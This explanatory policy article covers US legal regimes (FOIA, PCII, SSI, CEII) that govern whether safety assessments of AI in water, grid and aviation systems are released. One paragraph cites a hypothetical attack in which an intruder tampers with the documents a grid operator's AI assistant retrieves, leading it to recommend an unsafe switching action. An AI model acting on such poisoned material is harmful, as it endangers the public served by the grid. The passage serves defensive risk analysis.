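# Secrecy and accountability in safety assessments of AI used in critical infrastructure

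## What is a safety assessment of infrastructure AI, and why is its release disputed?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power grids, water supply, pipelines and railways. The United States adopted a similar legal definition in 2001, and federal policy divides the systems into 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport. Other countries draw the boundaries differently, but they nearly always define critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. Australia's main statute covers 11 sectors, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security research, adds that new software is hard to introduce into these systems because they have old equipment, depend heavily on one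 another and tolerate little failure.

Operators are the companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure. Many of them now use infrastructure AI, meaning an AI system that controls critical infrastructure or informs decisions about running it. A safety assessment is a document that describes how such a system could fail or be attacked, what tests it went through and what limits the harm. *Mitigating AI Risk*, a set of guidelines for operators from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), takes its definition of "safety" from the federal standards body NIST: under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A finding that a system is safe therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions the assessors had in mind.

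People disagree about who should see these documents. Details that let a resident or an inspector judge whether an AI system is safe may also show an attacker where it is weak. But if the operator withholds them, nobody outside can tell whether the work was done carefully. The dispute matters because a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water, as *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out.

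### Three uses already documented

The most detailed public account of AI directly controlling infrastructure comes from South Korea. Water plants add chlorine to kill microbes and a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle out or catch in filters. The right dose depends on the raw water. Staff at the state water company, K-water, used to test a sample in the laboratory, consult a reference table and set the dose by hand, and they needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the software that replaced this process. It reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, sorts the water into one of ten types, predicts and injects the dose, then corrects the dose from later readings. It repeats the analysis every one to five minutes. The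 company reports 43 plants in the program and savings of nearly $7 million a year, and promises "zero human error". The presentation gives no figures for wrong doses or for how often staff had to step in. This is normal for a conference talk, but it means outsiders can't learn about the system's failures from it.

American utilities are taking an interest. The American Water Works Association reports that its leaders toured K-water's Hwaseong plant in November 2025 (AWWA, 2025). In August 2026, Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announced a US trial of machine learning to control disinfectant dosing at a full-scale wastewater plant, with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts among the investigators.

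On the power grid, the documented uses are more modest. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes two forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts run two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead. In 2025, California's grid operator began piloting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to help handle requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance (Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). The vendor told Latitude Media that the tool searches hundreds of operating procedures and picks out the few that matter for a given request.

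The third use is air traffic management. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first deployed a tool called SMART at Washington-area airports in September 2026, according to *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026). SMART draws on about 200 data streams. It predicts traffic flows and possible conflicts before flights depart, and updates its planning recommendations through the day, according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*. The FAA bought it from the company Air Space Intelligence under a contract that the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in June in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The wider effort costs $875 million, and critics say in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) that it will not fix the bigger problems of air traffic control. Human controllers remain responsible for safety-critical work,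 according to the magazine Flying.

K-water's software changes the dose itself, while the American grid and aviation tools give information to a person, who then acts. An assessment of a controller mainly has to examine wrong actions and the physical limits that stop them, whereas an assessment of an advisory tool has to examine the risk that a person accepts bad advice. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an intruder tampers with the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant searches, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine, and a tired engineer short of time goes along with it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make a related distinction by matching four modes of human oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

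### Three documents that share a name

"Safety assessment" can refer to documents with quite different authors and contents, and arguments about disclosure go wrong when people mix them up.

An operator's assessment covers one system deployed at one site, and must account for that site's sensors, pumps and staff. An agency's assessment covers a sector. It describes patterns of risk across many sites and can do so without naming any plant. Several federal agencies assessed their sectors in 2024. A developer's assessment covers a general model before anyone has decided where to use it. AI companies often publish these assessments as "system cards".

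California's maintenance pilot shows why none of the three assessments can replace another. The developer of a language model can measure how often it invents facts, but not whether a control room in California would notice that the tool had left out a crucial procedure. DHS says more generally that AI risks to infrastructure depend heavily on context, so operators should account for their own circumstances. Because the operator's assessment is so specific, it is the most sensitive of the three, and most of the dispute is about it.

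### An invented example: the city water utility

The following example and all its figures are invented. A city's water utility draws from one river and runs one treatment plant. The utility has bought an AI controller that adjusts the coagulant and chlorine doses every five minutes, and its engineers have written an eight-part safety assessment of the controller.

| Part | What the invented assessment contains |
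| --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose and limits | The controller sets two chemical doses and nothing else. Staff must switch it off when the river's cloudiness passes a stated level. |
| 2. System layout | A diagram of the sensors, controller, pumps and network links, including the supplier's remote connection for updates. |
| 3. Hazards | Too little chlorine lets microbes survive; too much can make people ill; too little coagulant lets particles through the filters. Causes include faulty sensors, unusual river water and false readings from an intruder. |
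| 4. Test results | Engineers replayed two years of river data, then ran the controller for three months alongside staff who kept control of the pumps. Its dose fell outside the range staff would accept in 0.4% of readings, mostly during storms. |
| 5. Known weaknesses | No alarm sounds if the cloudiness sensor drifts slowly downward. The training data include only two algal blooms. |
| 6. Safeguards and manual fallback | Separate hardware caps both doses whatever the AI's output. A second chlorine meter guards the outflow. Staff can take over by hand within ten minutes. |
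| 7. Incident and near-miss log | One near miss: during a storm the controller gave too little chlorine for 40 minutes, and a worker noticed before the water left the plant. |
| 8. Supplier and model version | The supplier's name, the version number, the date of the last retraining and a list of changes since the tests. |

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but did not. The hardware cap in part 6 is an example of what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, in which designers limit an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

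The South Korean city of Daejeon scheduled its automatic AI coagulant injection system for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

### Who would read it

The public, here mostly the people who drink the water, would want to know whether to trust it. Few residents would study a network diagram, but a local reporter or council member might well ask why the utility switched the controller on with data from only two algal blooms, and who approved that.

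A regulator, which for drinking water is usually a state agency enforcing federal standards, would check the tests and safeguards against the rules and could order changes. It needs nearly all of the document, and the copy must be current because a supplier's update can make the test results outdated.

Other operators would look at the log and the version number. A utility two states away that runs the same version would want to know about the 40 minutes of low chlorine before its own storm season. It would learn from Part 5 which sensor to check.

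Courts would see the document only after someone had fallen ill. A judge or jury would use it to work out what the utility knew and when, because leaving a weakness that engineers had recorded unfixed is very different from missing it. Judges can also order a party to hand over a document while barring the other side from publishing it.

Independent evaluators, such as university laboratories or testing firms, would try to reproduce the results. To check the 0.4% figure, they would need, besides the written assessment, the river data and access to the controller, or at least a copy of it.

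### What the Freedom of Information Act does

In the United States, the standard way to get a government document is to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can file a request without giving a reason, including foreigners, newspapers, and a company's competitors. The agency must release the requested records it holds unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue, and in court the agency must justify what it withheld.

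Two FOIA exemptions matter most for infrastructure. Exemption 3 applies when another federal law forbids release and either leaves the agency no discretion or sets out particular criteria for withholding. Congress has passed several such laws for infrastructure, and they are the basis for the labels PCII (for information that companies volunteer to DHS), SSI (for transport security) and CEII (for the energy system).

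Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. For decades, many courts asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial or financial information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has given an assurance of privacy. In the water example, the supplier would probably claim Exemption 4 for much of part 8 and for any description of how its model works.

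When part of a document is exempt, FOIA still requires agencies to release any portion they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. An agency that held the water assessment might black out the layout and release the purpose and the hazards. How much the agency must release depends on the exemption, because some of the laws that Exemption 3 relies on protect whole submissions and leave little to separate.

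FOIA covers only federal agencies, and the invented utility belongs to a city, so a resident would have to use the state's public records law. Every state has one, but they vary considerably. Many exempt security plans for infrastructure. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that Virginia could limit its law to its own citizens. FOIA would matter only if a copy of the assessment reached a federal body such as the Environmental Protection Agency. If a private company owned the plant, neither kind of law would usually cover its internal files, and a requester could seek only what the company had given to a government.

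### The case for secrecy and the case for release

One argument for secrecy is that the document would help an attacker. Part 2 of the water assessment describes a way in, and part 5 names a sensor that can mislead the controller without setting off an alarm. Together, these details could save an intruder weeks of work. If the supplier has sold the same controller to fifty other cities, publication exposes them too, and a utility that cannot shut down its plant may take a long time to fix a flaw. Attackers can also use AI to speed up reconnaissance and adapt their attacks, as Thapa and colleagues note, so scattered details are more useful to them than they once were. ERCOT adds that data nobody used to consider sensitive may need protection once an AI system relies on them for critical decisions. Publication could also make engineers less candid. If they expect their words to appear in a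 newspaper or a lawsuit, they may write less down, and the regulator would then get a worse document too.

The case for release begins with residents, who bear the risk, cannot switch to another water supplier, and pay for the controller through their bills. The utility and the supplier both have reasons to play down a poor test result, and a reader with no stake in the purchase is more likely to ask about it. Paperwork can also look better than the practice behind it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian infrastructure organizations, and managers at all but one reported that staff used AI tools without approval. None described such use in safety-critical work, and the study found no major incidents, but the researchers warn that an organization can appear compliant while lacking the records to show real oversight. Secrecy also prevents other utilities from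 learning about a near miss, so they have to discover the same fault themselves. Residents have no source other than the assessment, whereas attackers can often learn a system's layout in other ways, such as breaking into the supplier.

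## How do US programs keep infrastructure information secret?

If the hypothetical water utility wanted to share its assessment with federal experts but keep it from the public, the obvious choice would be the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) label, which Congress created in 2002 for information submitted voluntarily. Three other federal labels apply to other sectors on quite different terms: Sensitive Security Information (SSI) for transport, Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) for energy, and the nuclear regulator's Safeguards Information for nuclear sites.

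### Volunteered reports before 2002

Before 2002, an operator that volunteered a safety report to a federal agency relied mainly on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, to keep it secret. Most courts judged confidentiality by a test that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set in 1974. A document qualified if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or cause the information's owner substantial competitive harm. Neither effect is easy to prove for a safety report about, for example, a faulty valve.

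In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit loosened the test for volunteered documents. The reports in dispute came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO collects candid comments from plant employees and circulates reports among its members on how nuclear plants are built and run. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the agency not pass them on without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, requested the reports under FOIA in 1984 and sued when the NRC refused.

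The NRC could have ordered its license holders to hand over the same information, which was awkward for its case. The trial judge thought volunteered reports would be more candid and timely anyway. In 1991 an appeals panel, which was less sure, asked for testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO. That testimony would have been useful, because later arguments about these programs often repeat the claim that secrecy encourages candor. But the full court vacated the panel's decision and reheard the case. In August 1992 it ruled seven to four that volunteered commercial information is confidential if its provider would not customarily release it to the public, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The new rule did not require anyone to show that release would cause harm.

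The advocacy group warned that an agency with the power to demand reports could now conspire with industry to accept them voluntarily and so keep them from the public. The group alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented. She thought companies could now make a category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to show a custom, with no independent check on whether the custom was reasonable.

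By 1992 a volunteered report had fairly strong protection, at least in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* explains why operators still did not trust it. Few other appeals courts had adopted the distinction between volunteered and compelled documents, so the outcome could depend on where a requester sued. Operators also worried about liability, and about state officials who might receive a document and then have to release it under state law. No FOIA exemption deals with either problem. Public interest groups replied that the existing exemptions were enough.

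President Bush's first proposal was one sentence long and exempted volunteered information about infrastructure vulnerabilities from FOIA. A House committee widened it and added protections that industry had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Senate's narrower bill would not have restricted civil lawsuits or imposed criminal penalties, and it would have let DHS release the harmless parts of a document. It would also have denied protection to anything a company submitted to satisfy a legal duty or win a grant. Congress enacted the full House text as the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

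### Taking the water assessment through PCII

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out most of the procedure in *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, part 29 of its rules on domestic security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of DHS, runs the program. CISA republished the rules in the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal, without changing their substance.

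The utility would first check whether its assessment qualifies. The information must not be customarily public, and it must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a "protected system". The U.S. Code defines that term to include software that affects the viability of an infrastructure facility, so an AI dosing controller fits. Qualifying information can concern attacks and other interference, or the ability to resist them, including past or planned vulnerability assessments, security tests and risk audits. Information about operational problems qualifies only to the extent that it relates to such interference.

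Most of the water assessment easily qualifies for protection, including the system layout, the known weaknesses, the safeguards and the hazards that involve an intruder. The near miss is harder to fit because a storm caused it. The Congressional Research Service reported that critics of the 2002 bill thought its wording was loose enough to cover accidental faults. The near miss might also qualify because the protection extends to any material reasonably necessary to explain the sensitive information or put it in context. When DHS finalized the rules in the Federal Register (2006), it declined to make submitters mark which passages were sensitive. A city that submitted all eight parts together would have a fair chance of getting them all labeled as protected, including the 40 minutes of low chlorine.

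The submission must also be voluntary, meaning only that DHS has not used legal power to compel it. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already demanded the assessment, the city could still volunteer a copy to DHS. Four commenters asked DHS to disqualify documents that other federal agencies had compelled, but DHS replied that the Act's wording did not support that. The Act does exclude information that someone submitted, or an agency relied on, in licensing or regulatory proceedings. DHS reads this as meaning its own proceedings, partly because it could not feasibly find out what every other agency in the country had received. An application for a DHS security grant also counts as voluntary.

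The city then adds a sentence to the document stating that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 Act. It also includes a signed certification with contact details, affirming that the information is not customarily public. City officials, companies, trade associations and individuals can submit information, but federal officials cannot, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*. In 2022, CISA changed an "and" in the rules to "or". The old wording had seemed to require anyone filing electronically to supply the required sentence twice.

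A document is provisionally protected as soon as the program office receives it, before anyone has judged whether it qualifies. The office has 30 days to acknowledge receipt and assign a tracking number. If something is missing, the office has 30 days to tell the city, which then has 30 days to fix the problem. A missing certification does not remove the provisional protection during this time.

The program manager then reviews the document "as soon as practicable". A commenter asked DHS for a deadline and DHS refused, so the rules allow provisional protection to last for years. The manager can also declare a whole category of information protected, and documents in that category count as validated as soon as they arrive, without individual review. Many of these documents come through a partner federal agency.

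If the office decides that the assessment does not qualify, it tells the city, which can argue its case, withdraw the document, or choose whether the office should return it, destroy it or keep it without protection. If the city does not answer within 30 days, the rejection becomes final and the office returns the document, or destroys it if returning it is impractical. A rejected document stays in federal files, where a FOIA request could reach it, only if the city chooses to leave it there, so the city risks little by applying.

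If the document qualifies, staff mark it as PCII. Only federal, state and local officials and their contractors may read it, and they must have PCII training, homeland security duties and a need to know, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *PCII Protections from Disclosure*. Readers from outside the federal government must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Officials may use the contents in a public warning without asking the city, but they must conceal the source and anything specific to it. Another utility could therefore learn that a certain kind of cloudiness sensor drifts, but not whose sensor drifted.

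The label has no expiry date. The office removes it if the submitter asks in writing, or if it finds that the information was already customarily public when submitted. DHS also used to remove the label if the information had since become public by legal means, or if federal law required its submission to DHS. It deleted both grounds in 2006, and it rejected proposals for regular reviews. If Congress ordered utilities to send AI assessments to DHS, the department could demand a new copy, but the volunteered copy would stay secret.

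### What the label does in law

The legal effects are in section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024):

- FOIA does not reach the document or the identity of whoever submitted it.
- State and local governments that receive the document may not release it under their own records laws. They may not pass it to anyone else without the submitter's written consent, and they may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime.
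- Without the submitter's written consent, no government body and no private party may use the document "directly" in a civil lawsuit under federal or state law, as long as the submitter acted in good faith.
- Without that consent, federal officials may not use or disclose it for purposes other than those of the Act. There are exceptions for criminal investigations and prosecutions, for Congress and its committees (on matters within their jurisdiction), and for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.
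- A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and loses the job.
- Submitting the document does not waive trade secret protection or any other legal privilege.
- Rules against private contact with officials who are deciding a matter do not apply to the document, and neither do the rules that govern federal advisory committees.

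The criminal penalty applies only to federal employees. DHS told commenters that it had no authority to extend the penalty to state staff or contractors, so it relies on written agreements with their governments. A company whose document leaked also could not sue under the Act.

The bar on using submitted information in civil lawsuits is the most powerful of these effects. Its scope is also the least clear, because the Act does not define "directly". DHS reads the bar to cover pretrial discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, as well as use at trial. DHS also extends it to drafts and copies kept by the submitter or by anyone who worked with the submitter. On that reading, a family made ill by a utility's water could not get the assessment from the utility, even though the utility has it on file. DHS argued that allowing discovery would deter companies from sharing information.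 A prosecutor who suspected a crime could still use the assessment.

DHS's web page for submitters partly conflicts with the regulation. It says that the protections apply only to the government's copy, not the one submitters keep, and that a city's original may still be open to a request under state law. If both the regulation and the web page are correct, the utility could refuse to give the document to the family's lawyers in discovery but have to give it to them in response to a public records request. The regulation carries more legal weight than a web page, but courts have hardly examined it. In October 2016 DHS reported that no one had successfully challenged the protections, and that the few state courts to mention them had done so as a side issue.

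### When a regulator already has the facts

The Act protects only the submission itself, so any government body or private party may obtain the same information in another lawful way and use it as the law allows. Volunteering a document to DHS does not satisfy a legal duty to give it to another agency.

Suppose the state drinking-water regulator already holds the controller's test results because its own rules require them. It can keep using them, rely on them in an enforcement order, and release them if state law requires it. The city cannot prevent this by sending a copy to DHS. If the regulator doesn't have the results, it can still use whatever power it has to demand them, but it cannot take the PCII copy from DHS and use it to fine the utility. The rules forbid such "collateral regulatory" use unless the PCII program manager and the submitter both consent in writing.

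This is harder to apply in practice. Some commenters told DHS that an official who had learned something from a PCII document would inevitably use it in other work. DHS replied that it would consider this when deciding who could see which information. A careful regulator might well decline to read the PCII copy, in case the utility later argued that an enforcement case had originated with it. The regulator would do better to demand its own copy before reading the PCII one.

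Litigants are in a weaker position than regulators. DHS allows that facts that exist independently of a submission, and that a litigant gets from another source, "can present a different question" from the submission itself. The raw chlorine readings from the night of the storm would probably qualify, but the submission's opinions and analyses would not, including the engineers' written finding that no alarm sounds when the cloudiness sensor drifts. That finding would be the most important evidence in a lawsuit about what the utility knew and when.

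Critics of the 2002 bill feared that companies would hide information that other agencies already collected and published, such as environmental data, by sending it to DHS. The rule on independently obtained information largely addresses this concern where another agency has its own power to collect the information. In 2012 Congress also confirmed that the rule permits disclosures under the federal whistleblower law. These protections don't help where no other body can demand the document.

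### Exemption 4 since 2019

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement, which also removed most of the reason for the 1992 distinction between volunteered and compelled documents. The case arose when a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and saw no good reason to give the word "two such radically different constructions" depending on whether the government had compelled the information. An assessment that a regulator requires can now be confidential as easily as one that an operator volunteers.

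Justice Breyer, with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would have kept a milder harm requirement, under which release must cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests before information could be withheld, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). He objected that FOIA exists partly to probe the relationship between government and business, and should not fail whenever both prefer secrecy. The advocacy group had raised much the same worry about the nuclear industry in 1992.

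The Court left open whether the government must also have promised to keep the information private. The Department of Justice still tells agencies to consider whether it made such a promise. The department also says that if an agency announces beforehand that it will publish a type of document, the document loses its confidential character when a company submits it. An agency that wanted AI assessments to be public could therefore settle the Exemption 4 question in advance by announcing that it will publish them.

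Exemption 4 now gives operators much of the protection from publication that they wanted from Congress in 2002. It does not restrict how others may use a document, so it does not keep the document out of a lawsuit or stop a regulator from acting on it. It also does not affect state records laws or protect the parts of a document that are not commercial or financial. An operator that chooses PCII today therefore gets mainly protection from litigants and regulators, with less added protection from newspapers than the program offered when it began.

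### SSI, CEII and Safeguards Information

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), sensitive security information (SSI) includes vulnerability assessments that the Department of Transportation or DHS directed, created, funded, approved or holds, whether or not anyone submitted them voluntarily. It also includes assessments that someone will give either department to support a federal security program. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines a vulnerability assessment as an examination of a transport asset, a pipeline or a transport-related automated system for its vulnerability to unlawful interference. A review of whether an intruder could corrupt the data feeds of SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool, seems clearly to fit this definition, but a study of how often SMART's forecasts are wrong does not.

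A safety assessment might still qualify as Sensitive Security Information (SSI). The National Archives' *CUI Category* lists the harms that justify the label, which differ by agency. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looks chiefly at harm to transport security, whereas the Department of Transportation can withhold information if it finds that release would harm transport safety or reveal trade secrets. The department therefore has more room to withhold an ordinary safety study. If a document is both SSI and Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 governs how federal agencies handle it, under the Code of Federal Regulations.

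The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) designates CEII, which is specific to the energy sector, and the Department of Energy has a parallel rule. The department's rule covers only the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the large generators that feed it, and excludes local distribution. An assessment of forecasting tools like those in Texas could contain CEII, but the department's rule would not cover an assessment of AI that switches neighborhood power lines.

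Safeguards Information is the strictest of the four and very narrow. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to protect detailed security measures for nuclear plants and materials, such as guard arrangements and the location of vital equipment. It does not cover general safety analysis, so the dispute over the INPO reports, which were about operating experience, concerned Exemption 4 instead.

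| | PCII | SSI | CEII | Safeguards Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Security of critical infrastructure in any sector | Transport security, including pipelines | Sensitive details of the energy system, above all the bulk-power grid | Detailed security measures for nuclear plants and materials |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary only | Either | Either | Mostly compulsory, through licensing |
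| Who decides | The PCII program manager at CISA | TSA, the Coast Guard or the Department of Transportation | FERC or the Department of Energy | The NRC sets the criteria; license holders apply them to their own documents |
| Who may read it | Trained officials and contractors with a need to know | People covered by the rule who have a need to know, including operators' staff | Agency staff, and outsiders who show a need and sign a nondisclosure agreement | People with a need to know who pass a background check |
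| Does protection expire? | No. It ends if the submitter asks, or if the information was already public on submission | No fixed term. TSA or the Coast Guard can end it by a written finding | Yes, after five years at most, unless the agency renews it | No fixed term. It ends when the information no longer meets the criteria |
| How to challenge it | FOIA appeal, then a lawsuit | FOIA appeal and lawsuit, or a petition to an appeals court against a TSA order | Appeal within the agency, then a federal court | FOIA appeal, then a lawsuit |

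A FOIA lawsuit over PCII is a weak remedy because the judge can decide whether the document meets the Act's definition but cannot order its release on public-interest grounds. The five-year limit on CEII is the only rule in the table that requires an agency to review a document again without being asked. Such reviews matter more for AI than for a dam or a substation, since a supplier may replace the model within a year or two. A PCII label on the water assessment would still apply after the controller it describes had been replaced.

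### Which label could cover the water assessment?

Of these programs, only Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) could cover the safety assessment of a treatment plant's AI controller. Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is for transport assets, Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) is for the energy system, and Safeguards Information is for nuclear sites. If the same supplier sold a version of the controller for pipelines, the security sections of that version's assessment could be SSI whether or not the operator wanted them to be.

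Even PCII protection is not certain. The plant has to count as critical infrastructure, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would be debilitating. A big city's only treatment plant probably meets that standard, but a village's might not if the definition is read literally. The city would also have to submit the document voluntarily.

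If the city did so, the label would cover the copy at DHS and any copies DHS shared. A copy the city gave to EPA in the ordinary way would not be PCII, and the state's public records law would still apply to the original in the city's files. A resident who wanted to read the near-miss log would therefore have a better chance of getting it from the city than from the federal government.

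## Why did so few companies volunteer information?

In 2002 Congress gave operators most of the legal protection they had asked for, but they submitted hardly any documents when the PCII program first opened. This suggests that fear of publicity and lawsuits was not the main thing holding them back.

### Counting the submissions

The program office opened in February 2004. In April, when it had 32 staff, DHS assistant secretary Robert Liscouski told a House hearing that two companies and two associations had submitted information, according to OMB Watch's *DHS Receives Few CII Submissions* (2004). By May the total was six. Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* quotes the program manager, Frederick Herr, as saying the low number was not necessarily bad news, because the office had worried that industry would dump data on it on the first day. At that stage the office accepted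 only physical documents sent directly to it.

By January 2006 the program had received 289 submissions, according to *Information Sharing* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The program office had validated 266 of these, rejected 14 and was still reviewing 8, and one submitter had withdrawn. Strict screening therefore can't explain the low numbers. For comparison, the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and water is only one of the sectors the program covers.

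Seven months later, submissions had risen tenfold and numbered "in the thousands", the program manager told ASIS International, the security professionals' association (*Sharing Critical Info with DHS Gets Easier*, 2006). That seems to be the latest official total in public. Neither the edition of DHS's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Program Frequently Asked Questions* archived in 2009 nor its 2016 web page *Using & Disseminating PCII* gives a count.

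DHS has apparently never published a breakdown by source either, so outsiders can't tell how many submissions came through partner agencies or government site visits. Its two documents show that these routes became central. From September 2006, companies could hand documents to DHS field staff or to other agencies that the program manager had approved. By 2009 the label also covered material from Site Assistance Visits, in which DHS staff assess a facility together with its owner. By 2016 DHS was using it for security surveys, a self-assessment tool for chemical plants and work on recovering from cyberattacks. The Department of Defense used it for information about its suppliers, and the health department for weaknesses in public health infrastructure. According to the 2009 document, only federal bodies, or programs that a federal employee oversees, could have whole categories of documents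 qualify on arrival.

A chemical plant that lets DHS staff in and answers their questions has volunteered information in the legal sense, but the government made the first contact and chose the questions. A thousand such records would show that DHS visits many sites, but they would be weak evidence of whether an operator that finds a weakness will report it unprompted. Even with submissions in the thousands, ASIS International described getting the private sector to share information willingly as the program's chief challenge.

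The PCII label did help with site visits. When DHS reviewed a cluster of chemical facilities in New York, federal officials got the information they needed on the spot, according to James Conrad of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. Without the label, he said, the companies would have had to send the information to Washington first.

### What GAO found in 2006

GAO's auditors worked from May 2005 to February 2006. They compared what the 2002 Act required with what DHS had done, read the 32 sets of public comments on the program's interim rules, and interviewed federal and state officials, public interest groups and industry bodies. The views of operators that had not taken part came mainly through their trade associations, so the audit is better evidence of how the program worked than of why any particular company did not volunteer information.

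Few companies volunteered information partly because DHS had not specified what it wanted. The Act defines the eligible information very broadly, and the interim rules repeated the definition. Program officials told GAO that companies would not know what to submit until DHS and the other agencies had worked out what information they needed. Maryland and California had joined because they had particular information in mind.

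DHS could not say how it would use the information either. It had issued no alert, advisory or warning based on PCII. The National Security Agency used one submission in a cyber investigation and found it of some value, but said it had not changed the conclusions. The agency did not plan to set up its own PCII program. DHS's intelligence analysts did not consider PCII essential because they worked on immediate threats, while most PCII concerned vulnerabilities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found its one submission more useful, and it led to general advice on dam security for a workshop.

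Companies also doubted that the protection would work. Submitters could not control which federal officials saw their documents. They had to send everything to DHS, even if they already had a trusted contact at another agency, because the program manager feared that a single leak elsewhere would ruin the program's reputation. The criminal penalty for leaks did not apply to state officials or contractors. No court had tested the Act, and DHS had missed three of its own deadlines in 2005 for issuing final rules.

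Finally, companies could not see what they would gain. They hoped for better analysis of threats, better-prepared emergency crews, and vulnerability studies for firms too small to pay for their own, but DHS was offering little of this. GAO cited an earlier paper by a council of industry sharing groups, which argued that the benefits of sharing are often hard to discern while the risks and costs are "direct and foreseeable". GAO hoped that more submissions would let the government give more back, which would in turn attract more submissions, but this had not begun to happen, with 289 documents submitted and no alerts issued.

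GAO made four recommendations, and its web page for the audit now lists all four as implemented:

| What GAO recommended | What DHS did |
| --- | --- |
| Set a deadline for the final rules | Issued them on September 1, 2006 |
| Define what information the government needs and how it will use it, and tell industry | Published answers to frequently asked questions on its website |
| Find out whether more control for submitters, or submission through other agencies, would bring in more | Allowed submission through other agencies, and automatic validation for set categories |
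| Offer incentives to attract more users, such as sharing between states | Accredited four states and eased sharing among accredited governments |

GAO had asked DHS to work out, sector by sector, which weaknesses and dependencies it needed to know about. The web page of general answers in the second row falls well short of that. Industry had asked for submitters to control who reads their documents, and the third row leaves this out. "Implemented" means only that DHS acted, not that companies became more willing to share.

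Ten years later, some companies were still unconvinced. In 2016, when DHS asked for comments on updating the rules, the Association of American Railroads wrote that its industry lacked confidence that officials would protect submissions or that anyone would be punished for breaches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy* (2021). CISA's 2022 revision, published in the Federal Register, did not address this complaint.

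### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was a second attempt to encourage sharing through legal protection, but it is much narrower than PCII. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details of an attack or a security weakness, such as the address an intruder's traffic comes from, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or blocking an attack. Only the parts of the invented water assessment that describe how an intruder could reach or mislead the controller could qualify, not the storm or the 40 minutes of low chlorine.

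The law strongly protects material that qualifies. A company that follows the law's procedures, which include removing unrelated personal information, cannot be sued for sharing with the government or another company. Competitors can share information with each other without breaching antitrust law. What companies share with the government is exempt from FOIA and state records laws. The law also contains a use limit, a rule that stops the government or a litigant from using submitted information for some purposes. This one bars agencies from using the indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

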